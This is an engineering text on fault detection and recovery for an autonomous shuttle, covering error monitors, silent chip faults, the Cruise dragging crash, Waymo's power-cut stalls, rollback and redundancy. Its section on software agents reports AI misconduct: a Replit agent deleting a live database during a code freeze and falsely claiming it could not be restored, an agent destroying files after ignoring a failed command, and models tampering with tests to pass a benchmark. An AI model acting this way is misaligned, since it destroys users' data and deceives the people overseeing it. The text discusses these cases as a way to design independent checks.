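Suppose one of these checks runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. The shuttle then stops needlessly every 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. If a real error occurs once in 10,000 hours, there are about 3,600 false alarms for each real error. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running day and night would make more than 8,000 needless stops a day, and a remote operator would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

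To stop the shuttle needlessly only once in 1,000 hours, the check can give only one false alarm in 36 million checks. Whether this is possible depends on how clearly errors stand out from normal variation. Suppose the difference between the two speed sensors normally follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. An alarm threshold of 0.43 m/s gives one false alarm in 100,000 checks, and a threshold of 0.54 m/s gives about one in 36 million. With the higher threshold, the shuttle misses errors of 0.5 m/s but still easily catches a reading of 8 that should be 10. Real sensors produce more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the team would have to measure the false-alarm rate on the road.

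Confirming an alarm often has a smaller drawback than raising the threshold. If the shuttle reacts only to two alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, the rate of false alarms falls to one in 10 billion checks, or one needless stop in about 32 years. Waiting for the second alarm delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, or 1 m of travel. But false alarms tend to persist, because a cloud of steam that interferes with the scanner now will probably still be there at the next check. If half of all false alarms repeat, confirmation only extends the interval between needless stops from 2.8 hours to 5.6. A check that uses a different sensor or principle is more likely to be independent, but it must also be good enough to detect real errors.

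### Monitors for learned components

Harder and colleagues rate a missed obstacle as a highly critical failure, but their list of the race car's signals shows no safety monitor for the outputs of its obstacle detectors. Monitors for learned components have no correct list of obstacles to compare with, so they have to rely on indirect signs of error.

Disagreement is the most direct of these signs. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires a majority of independent perception systems to confirm each object in a safety zone around the vehicle. Limiting the check to this zone avoids alarms about objects that pose no immediate danger. The monitor can flag an object that only one system reports, but not a pedestrian whom all of them miss, and systems with similar training may well miss the same people.

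A component can also estimate its own uncertainty. The race car combines satellite positions with data from motion sensors and wheel speeds to estimate its position and the likely error 100 times a second. If that error grows too large, the car slows down and uses only the satellite positions, which arrive 20 times a second. The car can estimate the error because its calculation includes an explicit model of the sensors' noise. A neural network's confidence score is less useful for finding missed objects, since an overlooked pedestrian may have no score.

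Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that detects when a network has missed objects in laser scans. It summarises the network's internal activity with simple statistics and looks across four consecutive scans for patterns that accompany misses. In 918 of the 6,019 street scans tested, the network had missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. Given one scan with a miss and one without, the monitor scored the scan with the miss higher 70% of the time. A version that used single scans was right 69% of the time. Using the network's own confidence was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and higher confidence scores.

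The table shows how different thresholds would affect TRIM. The last column is calculated from the number of good and bad scans in the test.

| Bad scans caught | Good scans flagged | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4.4 |

At two scans a second, even the threshold that misses half the bad scans would give a false alarm about every two seconds, which is too often for a shuttle to stop each time. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supplementary signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. A shuttle company might use it to choose recordings for retraining.

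The test may also count many misses that hardly matter. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rated perception errors by the braking, lost speed or evasive steering they would cause. In two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds. For the shuttle, losing half a second is harmless when an obstacle is 30 m ahead but leads to a collision when it is 15 m ahead, so a useful monitor should concentrate on nearer obstacles.

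Robots that repeat a few tasks are easier to monitor than cars. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle. The network learns to predict what the camera should show a moment later from recent images and the robot's commands, and the monitor raises an alarm if the real image is too unlikely. They compared it with other monitors on 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs.

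| Monitor | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next view, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Detector of unfamiliar observations, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three control networks | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Vision-language model watching the wrist video | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The 2.5% false-alarm rate comes from two runs out of 80, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When Huang and colleagues trained the monitor four times, it averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms. It detected 98.7% of the 230 failures that the researchers had induced, but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. The natural failures are probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform in service.

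The detector of unfamiliar observations caught only one of ten cases in which the wrist camera froze, because it evaluates each moment separately and a frozen image looks normal. The prediction monitor caught nine, but Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for such a simple fault. A few lines of code can detect that the pixels have stopped changing.

Their results with two cameras also show that requiring confirmation can reduce detection. When both cameras had to raise an alarm, none of the 80 successful runs had a false alarm, but detection fell to 45.6%. The fixed camera, which had a poorer view of the instrument, detected only 46.2% of failures by itself, and a system that requires two sources to agree can never detect more failures than the weaker source detects alone.

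The wrist-camera monitor took 0.98 s on average to raise an alarm after a failure began, and 3.4 s when the needle started in an unusual place. At 10 m/s the shuttle would travel almost 10 m during the average delay, so a monitor this slow could not meet the shuttle's half-second limit. Speed alone doesn't show that a detector works well, though, because one that raises an alarm immediately on every run is fast but useless, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out.

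Huang and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score in 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 5%. This method, called *conformal prediction*, needs no examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also uses it to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run. For the shuttle, a false alarm in 5% of its five-minute trips would mean a needless stop every 100 minutes on average. To guarantee that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000 per trip, the team would need at least 999 successful trips to set the threshold.

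The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, for example if all the trips took place in summer and the shuttle then drives through snow. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make both the detector and its threshold more robust by including deliberately altered scenes.

Planners can fail in at least two ways that call for different monitors. An erratic planner produces conflicting plans, for instance by steering left of a parked van and then right half a second later. A monitor can detect this by comparing the overlapping parts of successive plans. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes this method for robots, and it needs no training data. A stalled planner produces consistent plans but makes no progress, for instance when the shuttle waits behind a parked van that it has mistaken for traffic. Only a check on progress will detect this fault. The team might set an alarm for any shuttle that has moved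 less than 10 m in a minute without being stopped by a red light or a boarding passenger.

### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is trained only on familiar examples but has to recognise everything else. An unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause an error, as the network may handle a new kind of lorry correctly. Still, a shuttle that could reliably recognise such inputs could slow down for them.

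In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They consider a collection of possible worlds, each pairing a distribution of familiar inputs with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. They call detection *learnable* for that collection if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error in each world.

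"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn the best detector in every possible world, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of the familiar images are dark blurs and half of the images in service are unfamiliar. In one world, all the unfamiliar images are dark blurs too. The best detector rejects every blur and is wrong 5% of the time, while one that accepts blurs is wrong 50% of the time. In another world, no unfamiliar image is a blur, so the best detector accepts blurs and can be right every time. The training images are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm cannot learn which rule to use, however many images it trains on.

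Fang and colleagues found that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They found more favourable cases, such as when there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data and the detector's design suits them. Their results support detecting images that differ clearly from the training set in content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

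Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed differ from world to world. They proved that even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for learnability, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps that could contain either familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

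Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a minimum distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if the familiar and unfamiliar groups do not overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly enough.

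The shuttle team therefore has to specify what kind of unfamiliar input it expects to detect. A camera image from inside a car wash is probably far from anything in the training set, but an image of a child in a carnival costume at dusk may be very close to images of an ordinary child or a litter bin, and no theorem guarantees that a detector will flag it as unfamiliar.

### Chips that miscalculate silently

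All these monitors run on chips that can produce wrong results. When a chip does so without crashing or reporting an error, the fault is called *silent data corruption*. Radiation causes some of it, but defective chips cause most of the cases that now worry operators of large data centres.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. In tests, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours, and it kept doing so. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for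 bit flips caused by radiation.

The two largest accounts of the cause disagree. Mitra and colleagues attribute the problem to manufacturing defects, including some that show up only after early wear. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to gradual ageing. In *SDCs in the Wild*, they studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) that ByteDance had used to train language models. Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year. Some early defects may take that long to show, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

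Error-correcting memory, the standard protection, hardly helps against these faults. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the faults and the error counts from the GPUs' memory, because the arithmetic was wrong before the memory stored the result. Error-detecting codes inside the arithmetic circuits would help only partly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million simulator hours and found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so a parity bit would miss many of them.

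Operators therefore look for defective chips in several ways. On one Google platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and later tests during idle time or repairs found 29%. Suspicious events such as crashes revealed another 49%, and checks that programmers had built into important services revealed 10%. Meta runs one set of tests on every machine every 45 to 60 days and a faster set, which takes milliseconds to seconds, alongside normal work. A third system looks for unusual patterns of software errors on particular processor cores, and Meta reports that this system outperforms the tests by 41%.

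Ordinary stress tests miss more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, because many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. A defective GPU might fail every time it repeats a calculation, or only once in 100 million repetitions. ByteDance's engineers instead repeat the training steps that went wrong, with the same data, on two groups of GPUs and compare the results. They first had to remove every source of random variation from the software, so that healthy GPUs would produce identical bits and any difference would indicate a defect. Comparing checksums only where one group of GPUs passes results to the next adds 3% to the running time. Checking after every operation would add 684%, and on two GPUs it made the fault appear less often. The method has dealt with 40 incidents.

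A monitor can also check for corruption during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected faults while training two small language models and caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other. When only ten numbers were corrupted, it caught just over 40%. It gave one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. That rate would be too high for a check that stops the shuttle, because at ten checks a second it would stop the shuttle needlessly about every three minutes. In training, the rate barely matters because a false alarm only means repeating one step.

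### Checking what a software agent has done

A software agent can get its task wrong even when all its hardware works. Suppose the agent that maintains the shuttle company's maps has to mark a street as closed on 40 routes. It changes 39 and reports that it finished all 40. No watchdog timer expires and every database entry is plausible, so these checks miss the error.

The agent's report is weak evidence because it comes from the same model that made the mistake. If the agent lost track of a route while editing, it will probably leave that route out of its report too. Training can make this worse if graders reward reports of success without checking them. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a user's live database. It then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but the user tried one and it worked.

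Even a fairly honest agent's report of success adds little information when mistakes are rare. Suppose the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong and reports success after 99% of its correct actions and 80% of its mistakes. The chance that an action was a mistake is 0.1% before the report and 0.08% after a report of success. If a separate check catches 95% of mistakes and passes nearly all correct actions, the chance that an action that passes was a mistake is 0.005%.

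Automated tests are the usual separate check on code, but an agent can pass them without doing the task. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from October 2025, consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated the cheating.

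Honest work can also pass the tests and still be inadequate. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work, often because documentation or new tests were missing. Later models are much more capable, but a test still covers only what its author thought to include.

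The strongest checks examine the state of the world after an action. For the closed street, a separate program with its own access to the database could load all 40 routes and search each one for the street. It needs no information about how the agent made the changes, and it would find an unchanged route whether the agent had skipped it, saved it to the wrong file or lost the connection halfway. The program should get the list of 40 routes from the original work order, because a list from the agent might contain only 39.

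## Recovering after an error is detected

When a check finds the one route that the shuttle company's agent forgot to change, an employee can correct it that afternoon. But the shuttle itself has to recover from an error while moving at 10 m/s, and it cannot return to where it was a moment ago.

Recovery consists of *error handling*, which removes the error from the system's state, and *fault handling*, which keeps the error's cause from producing another. If the shuttle discards a wrong speed of 8 m/s and reads the sensor again, it has handled the error. But if the sensor is broken, the errors will continue until the shuttle handles the fault by no longer using that sensor.

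### Rollback, rollforward and compensation

Error handling takes three forms, according to Lussier and colleagues. *Rollback* returns the system to an earlier saved state, called a *checkpoint*. *Rollforward* moves it to a new state without the detected error, often one in which it can do less. *Compensation* uses redundant information in the erroneous state to work out the correct one.

Error-correcting memory uses compensation. One parity bit can show that a bit has flipped but not which one. Three parity bits can locate the flip if each covers a different group of the four bits that store the shuttle's speed. Suppose the first covers bits 1, 2 and 4, the second bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third bits 2, 3 and 4. When a particle changes 1010 to 1000, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. Only bit 3 is in both failing groups but not in the first, so the memory flips it back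 before the planner receives the speed. If two bits flip at once, this small code would wrongly flip a third. Computer memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flip and detect two.

Rollback is the most popular form of recovery, but Lussier and colleagues consider it slow, resource-intensive and poorly suited to strict deadlines. It also has to return the system to a checkpoint saved before the error began. Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, point out that an error may exist for some time before it is detected, so a recent checkpoint may already contain it. For example, if a speed sensor drifts by 0.01 m/s every second and the alarm threshold is 0.5 m/s, the alarm comes after 50 seconds, and every checkpoint saved during that time contains part of the error.

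For a moving vehicle, even a correct checkpoint is out of date. Suppose a shuttle's planner crashes and restores a checkpoint from two seconds ago, in which a stationary obstacle is 30 m ahead. The obstacle is now 10 m ahead. If the planner relied on the checkpoint, the shuttle would travel another 17.5 m before braking, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed. The shuttle can safely restore data that does not change during a trip, such as its program and map, but it has to measure its surroundings again.

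Rollforward therefore suits physical systems better. A robot whose plan has partly failed can repair it by replacing the actions that are no longer possible. If the repair fails, the robot can stop, go to a safe state if necessary, and make a new plan from its current position. If a lorry blocks the next stop, the shuttle might repair its plan by letting passengers out at the following stop. If its brakes have weakened, every part of the plan that assumed braking at 4 m/s² is wrong, so the shuttle needs a new plan.

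Error handling cannot reverse a collision. The shuttle can restore its memory to its state before the impact, but the person it hit will still be injured. The shuttle can only enter the least harmful state available, which usually means staying where it is and calling for help.

### Keeping the fault from acting again

Fault handling has four steps. *Diagnosis* identifies the faulty part, *isolation* keeps the system from using it, *reconfiguration* gives its work to other parts, and *reinitialisation* restarts the system in its new arrangement. If the shuttle's two speed sensors disagree, it might diagnose the fault by using its laser scanner to measure how fast it is approaching a lamp post. It would then ignore the sensor that disagrees with the scanner, use the other one, and lower its top speed because it no longer has a second sensor for comparison.

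Many faults need none of this because they are gone by the time the system reacts. A particle that flips a bit does not damage the memory, so trying again is enough. The shuttle can count errors to tell such a fault from a broken part. Suppose each shuttle averages one harmful bit flip a year, so the chance of another within an hour of the first is about 1 in 8,760. Suppose also that one detected error in 100 comes from a broken part that will produce another error within the hour. If a second error appears in that time, the odds are almost 90 to 1 that a part is broken. The shuttle can therefore retry after the first error and switch to a spare after the second, provided the retry fits within the half-second its requirement allows.

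Restarting can take much longer. Siewiorek and Narasimhan distinguish a *hot* restart, which resumes all operations where they stopped, from a *warm* one, which saves only some of them, and a *cold* one, which reloads the whole system. If a cold restart of the planner takes 20 seconds, a shuttle at full speed would travel 200 m. A second computer must therefore take over driving, or at least stop the shuttle, before the restart begins.

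A sensor with a loose cable may work again for a minute and then fail. If the shuttle readmitted the sensor each time, the shuttle would keep switching between configurations, with a chance of error at every switch. It is simpler to leave the sensor out until a mechanic has looked at it. A repaired part must also match the current state of the others before it rejoins them.

The time available for recovery depends on the system. Siewiorek and Narasimhan write that a spacecraft cruising between planets has days to respond to an outage, while an aircraft has milliseconds. When most spacecraft detect an error, they enter a "safe" mode in which they switch off everything inessential, turn their solar panels towards the sun and wait for commands. The spacecraft does nothing irreversible, such as firing a rocket, while its condition is in doubt. Engineers on the ground may take weeks to find a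 way round the fault. The spacecraft can wait that long because there is usually nothing nearby for it to hit.

### Stopping, continuing or handing over

A vehicle on a road has four options after a fault, and each needs different conditions.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Others can see the vehicle and get past it, or it can't confirm that the way ahead is clear | Collisions from behind; blocked traffic; stranded passengers |
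| Continue with reduced ability | The remaining equipment is good enough for a lower speed, and this is a bad place to stop | A second fault, with less equipment left to handle it |
| Continue fully | A spare does the whole job, and the vehicle can still handle another fault | The operator puts off the repair |
| Hand over to a person | The person has time, attention, a good view and working controls | A late or mistaken response |

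Vehicle engineers call the usual end point a *minimal risk condition*. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Despite its name, Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, and the SAE document that defines the term disclaims any role as a safety standard. The UN uses the more modest word "mitigated".

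The stopping place can vary widely. ISO (2024) separates manoeuvres that end in the traffic lane from those that end on the shoulder. Proposed guidance on the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

If any stop counts, a badly designed vehicle meets the definition as easily as a good one. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes separating the condition a vehicle can *attain* from the one people should *expect* of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a deer destroys the vehicle's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain, but the vehicle itself could still have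 reached the shoulder. In that case the automated driving system has failed, even if it made the best choice it had left. The essay acknowledges that it is hard to draw the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

The distinction between stopping safely and stopping anywhere matters for SAE's levels of driving automation. At level 4 the system must reach a safe state by itself. At level 3 it does all the driving while it works, but after a failure the human driver must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, as the blog Safe Autonomy (2021) explains. If stopping anywhere counted as safe, a level 3 car that halted in its lane when the driver didn't respond would qualify as level 4.

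Handing control to a person takes time. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop on its own. The shuttle covers 100 m in ten seconds at full speed, eight times its stopping distance. Its passengers have no controls, so it can hand over only to a remote operator, who must first connect to the vehicle and work out what has happened. The operator is more useful for deciding whether a stationary shuttle should move.

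Brief planning faults call for a less drastic response than stopping. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) gives a driving planner a series of fallbacks, used in order. If the planner produces no acceptable command, the car continues its last planned manoeuvre, since each plan covers some time ahead. If that is no longer safe, the car follows a fail-safe path calculated along with the plan, using worst-case assumptions about what other road users will do. The last fallback is an emergency stop. In one simulation, Spieker and colleagues made the lane-change routine too optimistic, and the car moved in front of a fast vehicle and caused a collision. With the checks and fallbacks in place, the car rejected the lane change, slowed down and stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

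The emergency stop is the only layer that the planner does not check before using it, because there is no alternative left. Spieker and colleagues therefore want it to be simple and to work without any understanding of the scene. That makes it dependable, but it also means the car can stop somewhere dangerous, such as in a tunnel.

### One broken scanner in two places

Suppose the shuttle's laser scanner fails 250 m before the next place it can pull off the road. Its cameras still work, but without the scanner it may drive no faster than 5 m/s. At that speed it would get there in 50 seconds, within the 60 seconds its requirement allows. If it instead stops immediately, a recovery crew will need 20 minutes to reach it.

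In the first case the shuttle is in a lit tunnel with no shoulder and 300 vehicles an hour behind it. In the second it is on a quiet residential street with 12 vehicles an hour. The probabilities in the table are invented, but a real team would need estimates of the same quantities.

| | Tunnel | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that come up behind in 20 minutes | 100 | 4 |
| Chance that each one hits the stopped shuttle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
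| **Chance of a collision if it stops** | **1%** | **0.004%** |
| Chance of a person or object in its path in the next 250 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the cameras miss it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| **Chance of a collision if it continues** | **0.04%** | **0.02%** |

In the tunnel, continuing is more than 20 times safer than stopping. Most of the 0.04% risk from continuing comes from the four or so vehicles that catch up with the slow shuttle. The table gives each of these vehicles the same chance of hitting the slow shuttle as of hitting a stopped one. Objects missed by the cameras add little to the risk, so continuing would still be safer if the cameras missed ten times as many. On the quiet street, stopping is five times safer, because people are more likely to step into the road and the traffic behind is light. Similarly, in BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on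 a fast road pulls onto the hard shoulder, while a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward scanner may halt immediately.

The calculation counts all collisions equally, although a lorry running into the shuttle in a tunnel could injure everyone aboard. Weighting them by severity would strengthen the case for leaving the tunnel. On the street, it might strengthen or weaken the case for moving, since the collision to avoid there is between the shuttle and a pedestrian.

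The example also shows that the shuttle's equipment list needs a separate rule for finishing a trip safely. A rule that permits driving without the scanner only in daylight is sensible for starting a trip, but it would force the shuttle to stop in the tunnel. The shuttle also has to know that it is in a tunnel, where satellite positioning does not work, so it needs another way to track its position on the map.

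### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

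The car moved as part of its programmed fallback. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose the response after every crash, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the subsystem mistook a frontal collision for a side collision and chose to pull over. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed. The car did not need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, but it failed to recognise this.

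The fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. The car had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and it braked only for an unidentified obstacle. Her legs were visible to a side camera while the car dragged her, but the software did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel spin. The software registered this much cruder signal as a vehicle fault and gradually stopped the car. Otherwise, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

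Koopman reports that the engineering firm analysing the crash found no hardware or software failure. By the 2004 definitions there was still a design fault, because the software allowed the car to move after hitting something it had not identified. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff. They connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over, and could see and hear that it had hit someone. Waiting ten seconds would probably have been enough. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

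California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging in a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said the updated car would have remained stationary on October 2. This doesn't show how the update would handle other collisions that the subsystem might misread. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer. Nine people, including leaders of its legal and safety teams, left in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

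Reporting rules can fail to cover fallbacks that go wrong before the vehicle stops. The UN text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its safe state but comes into conflict with others on the way, another gap that SAE pointed out, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Cruise car, for example, did eventually stop. An injury would presumably have to be reported under another category, but a pullover that forced a cyclist to swerve might not be reported at all.

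### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

If every car waited for a person whenever it was uncertain, the Cruise crash would have been less severe, but the roads would sometimes fill with waiting cars. This happened to Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

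Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days after the power cut. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

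A rise in requests for help can leave most of a fleet stopped. Suppose 1,000 shuttles share 25 remote operators, and each request takes a minute to answer. If each shuttle asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute, and the operators can answer 25. In a power cut, each shuttle needs help again after every six minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 25 requests a minute, so only 25 × 6 = 150 shuttles are driving at any moment. Another 25 are getting an answer, and the other 825 are stopped in the road, waiting for one.

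A fleet's fallback can therefore fail even when each vehicle works as designed. Estimates of how many operators a fleet needs usually assume that vehicles run into trouble independently, but a power cut, a flood or a phone network failure affects them all at once. Doubling the staff to 50 would still leave 650 shuttles waiting. If the software could handle nine out of ten of these junctions by itself, demand would return to about its normal level and the queue would clear.

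Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests to remote staff. It announced a fleet-wide software update that would alert the cars to regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency response procedures and its work with first responders. The update makes the cars rely less on remote staff at dark junctions, so any mistakes the staff used to catch there will now happen on the road.

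Cruise needed more human confirmation because collisions with unidentified objects are rare and moving afterwards can do irreversible harm. Waymo needed less because cars meet dark traffic lights thousands of times in a power cut, and a cautious car can usually cross those junctions safely. The shuttle company could require confirmation after every collision, answer those requests first, and let the shuttles handle dark lights themselves. The shuttles also need somewhere harmless to wait, such as the kerb before a junction, in case no answer comes.

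### Undoing what a software agent has done

Rollback is more useful to software agents because much of what they change is data. Before the shuttle company's agent edits its maps, a separate program can save a copy of every file and restore it if a later check fails. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete a database by mistake can also delete the backup. Restoring the copy also discards any changes others have made since it was saved. If the fleet records 3,000 trips an hour, restoring a four-hour-old copy of the trip database loses 12,000 valid records.

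Restoring a saved copy does not undo what the agent has done outside the company's computers, such as sending a message to passengers or making a payment. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long database job into steps and giving each step a *compensating action* that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, then the second, then the first. Despite the name, this is closer to rollforward than to compensation in the LAAS sense, because a refund creates a new state and does not restore the old one. A correction may also arrive too late, after a passenger who read that a route was closed has left for another stop.

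The order of the steps matters when one of them has no compensating action. Suppose a job has five steps, each with a 2% chance of failing, and the step with no compensating action is sending the message to passengers. If the agent sends the message first, there is a 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% chance that at least one of the four later steps will fail. Sending the message last prevents this.

An incident in July 2025 shows how one undetected error can make data unrecoverable. As Benj Edwards reported for Ars Technica that month, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and tried to move the files there one by one. According to the user's reconstruction, Windows treated each move as an instruction to rename the file, so each file replaced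 the one before it. Checking that the folder existed or keeping a copy of the files would have prevented the loss.

A Replit agent deleted a user's database in the same month, but the platform could roll it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development would damage only a copy. This separation isolates the live data before a fault occurs, and it works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as the Replit agent did when it made changes during a code freeze.

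Agents also have to recover from errors in their own reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The 14 models tested often corrected a mistake in the message but continued from it when it appeared in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could apparently correct these mistakes but did not do so without a prompt.

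An agent's earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and altered the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the next step wrong, and larger models were affected too. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. For an agent that doesn't reason this way, restoring both the conversation and the files to a point before the mistake may be better than pointing out the mistake and continuing.

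Undo can be part of an agent's normal operation. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The agents may take only actions that the system can undo, and if a repair makes the service worse, the system reverses it before they try another. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents, but the comparison was between whole systems and did not isolate the effect of undo.

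When an employee must approve an action that nobody can undo or offset, the request is most useful if it describes the action's effect instead of the agent's reason for it. For example, before a delete command runs, a separate program can find the records it would remove and report that there are 12,000 trip records, 11,950 of which have no backup. An employee who expected the agent to remove 50 duplicates would see at once that something was wrong.

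## Redundant copies and diverse designs

When two of the shuttle's computers disagree, a third can break the tie. In *triple modular redundancy*, three units do the same job and a voter outputs the result that at least two give. This works well when the units fail independently, and most of the difficulty is in finding out whether they do.

### Two out of three

Suppose three computers each calculate the shuttle's stopping distance, and each is right with probability r, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all three are right is r³. The chance that one particular pair is right and the third computer is wrong is r²(1 − r), and there are three such pairs. The vote is therefore right with probability

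r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

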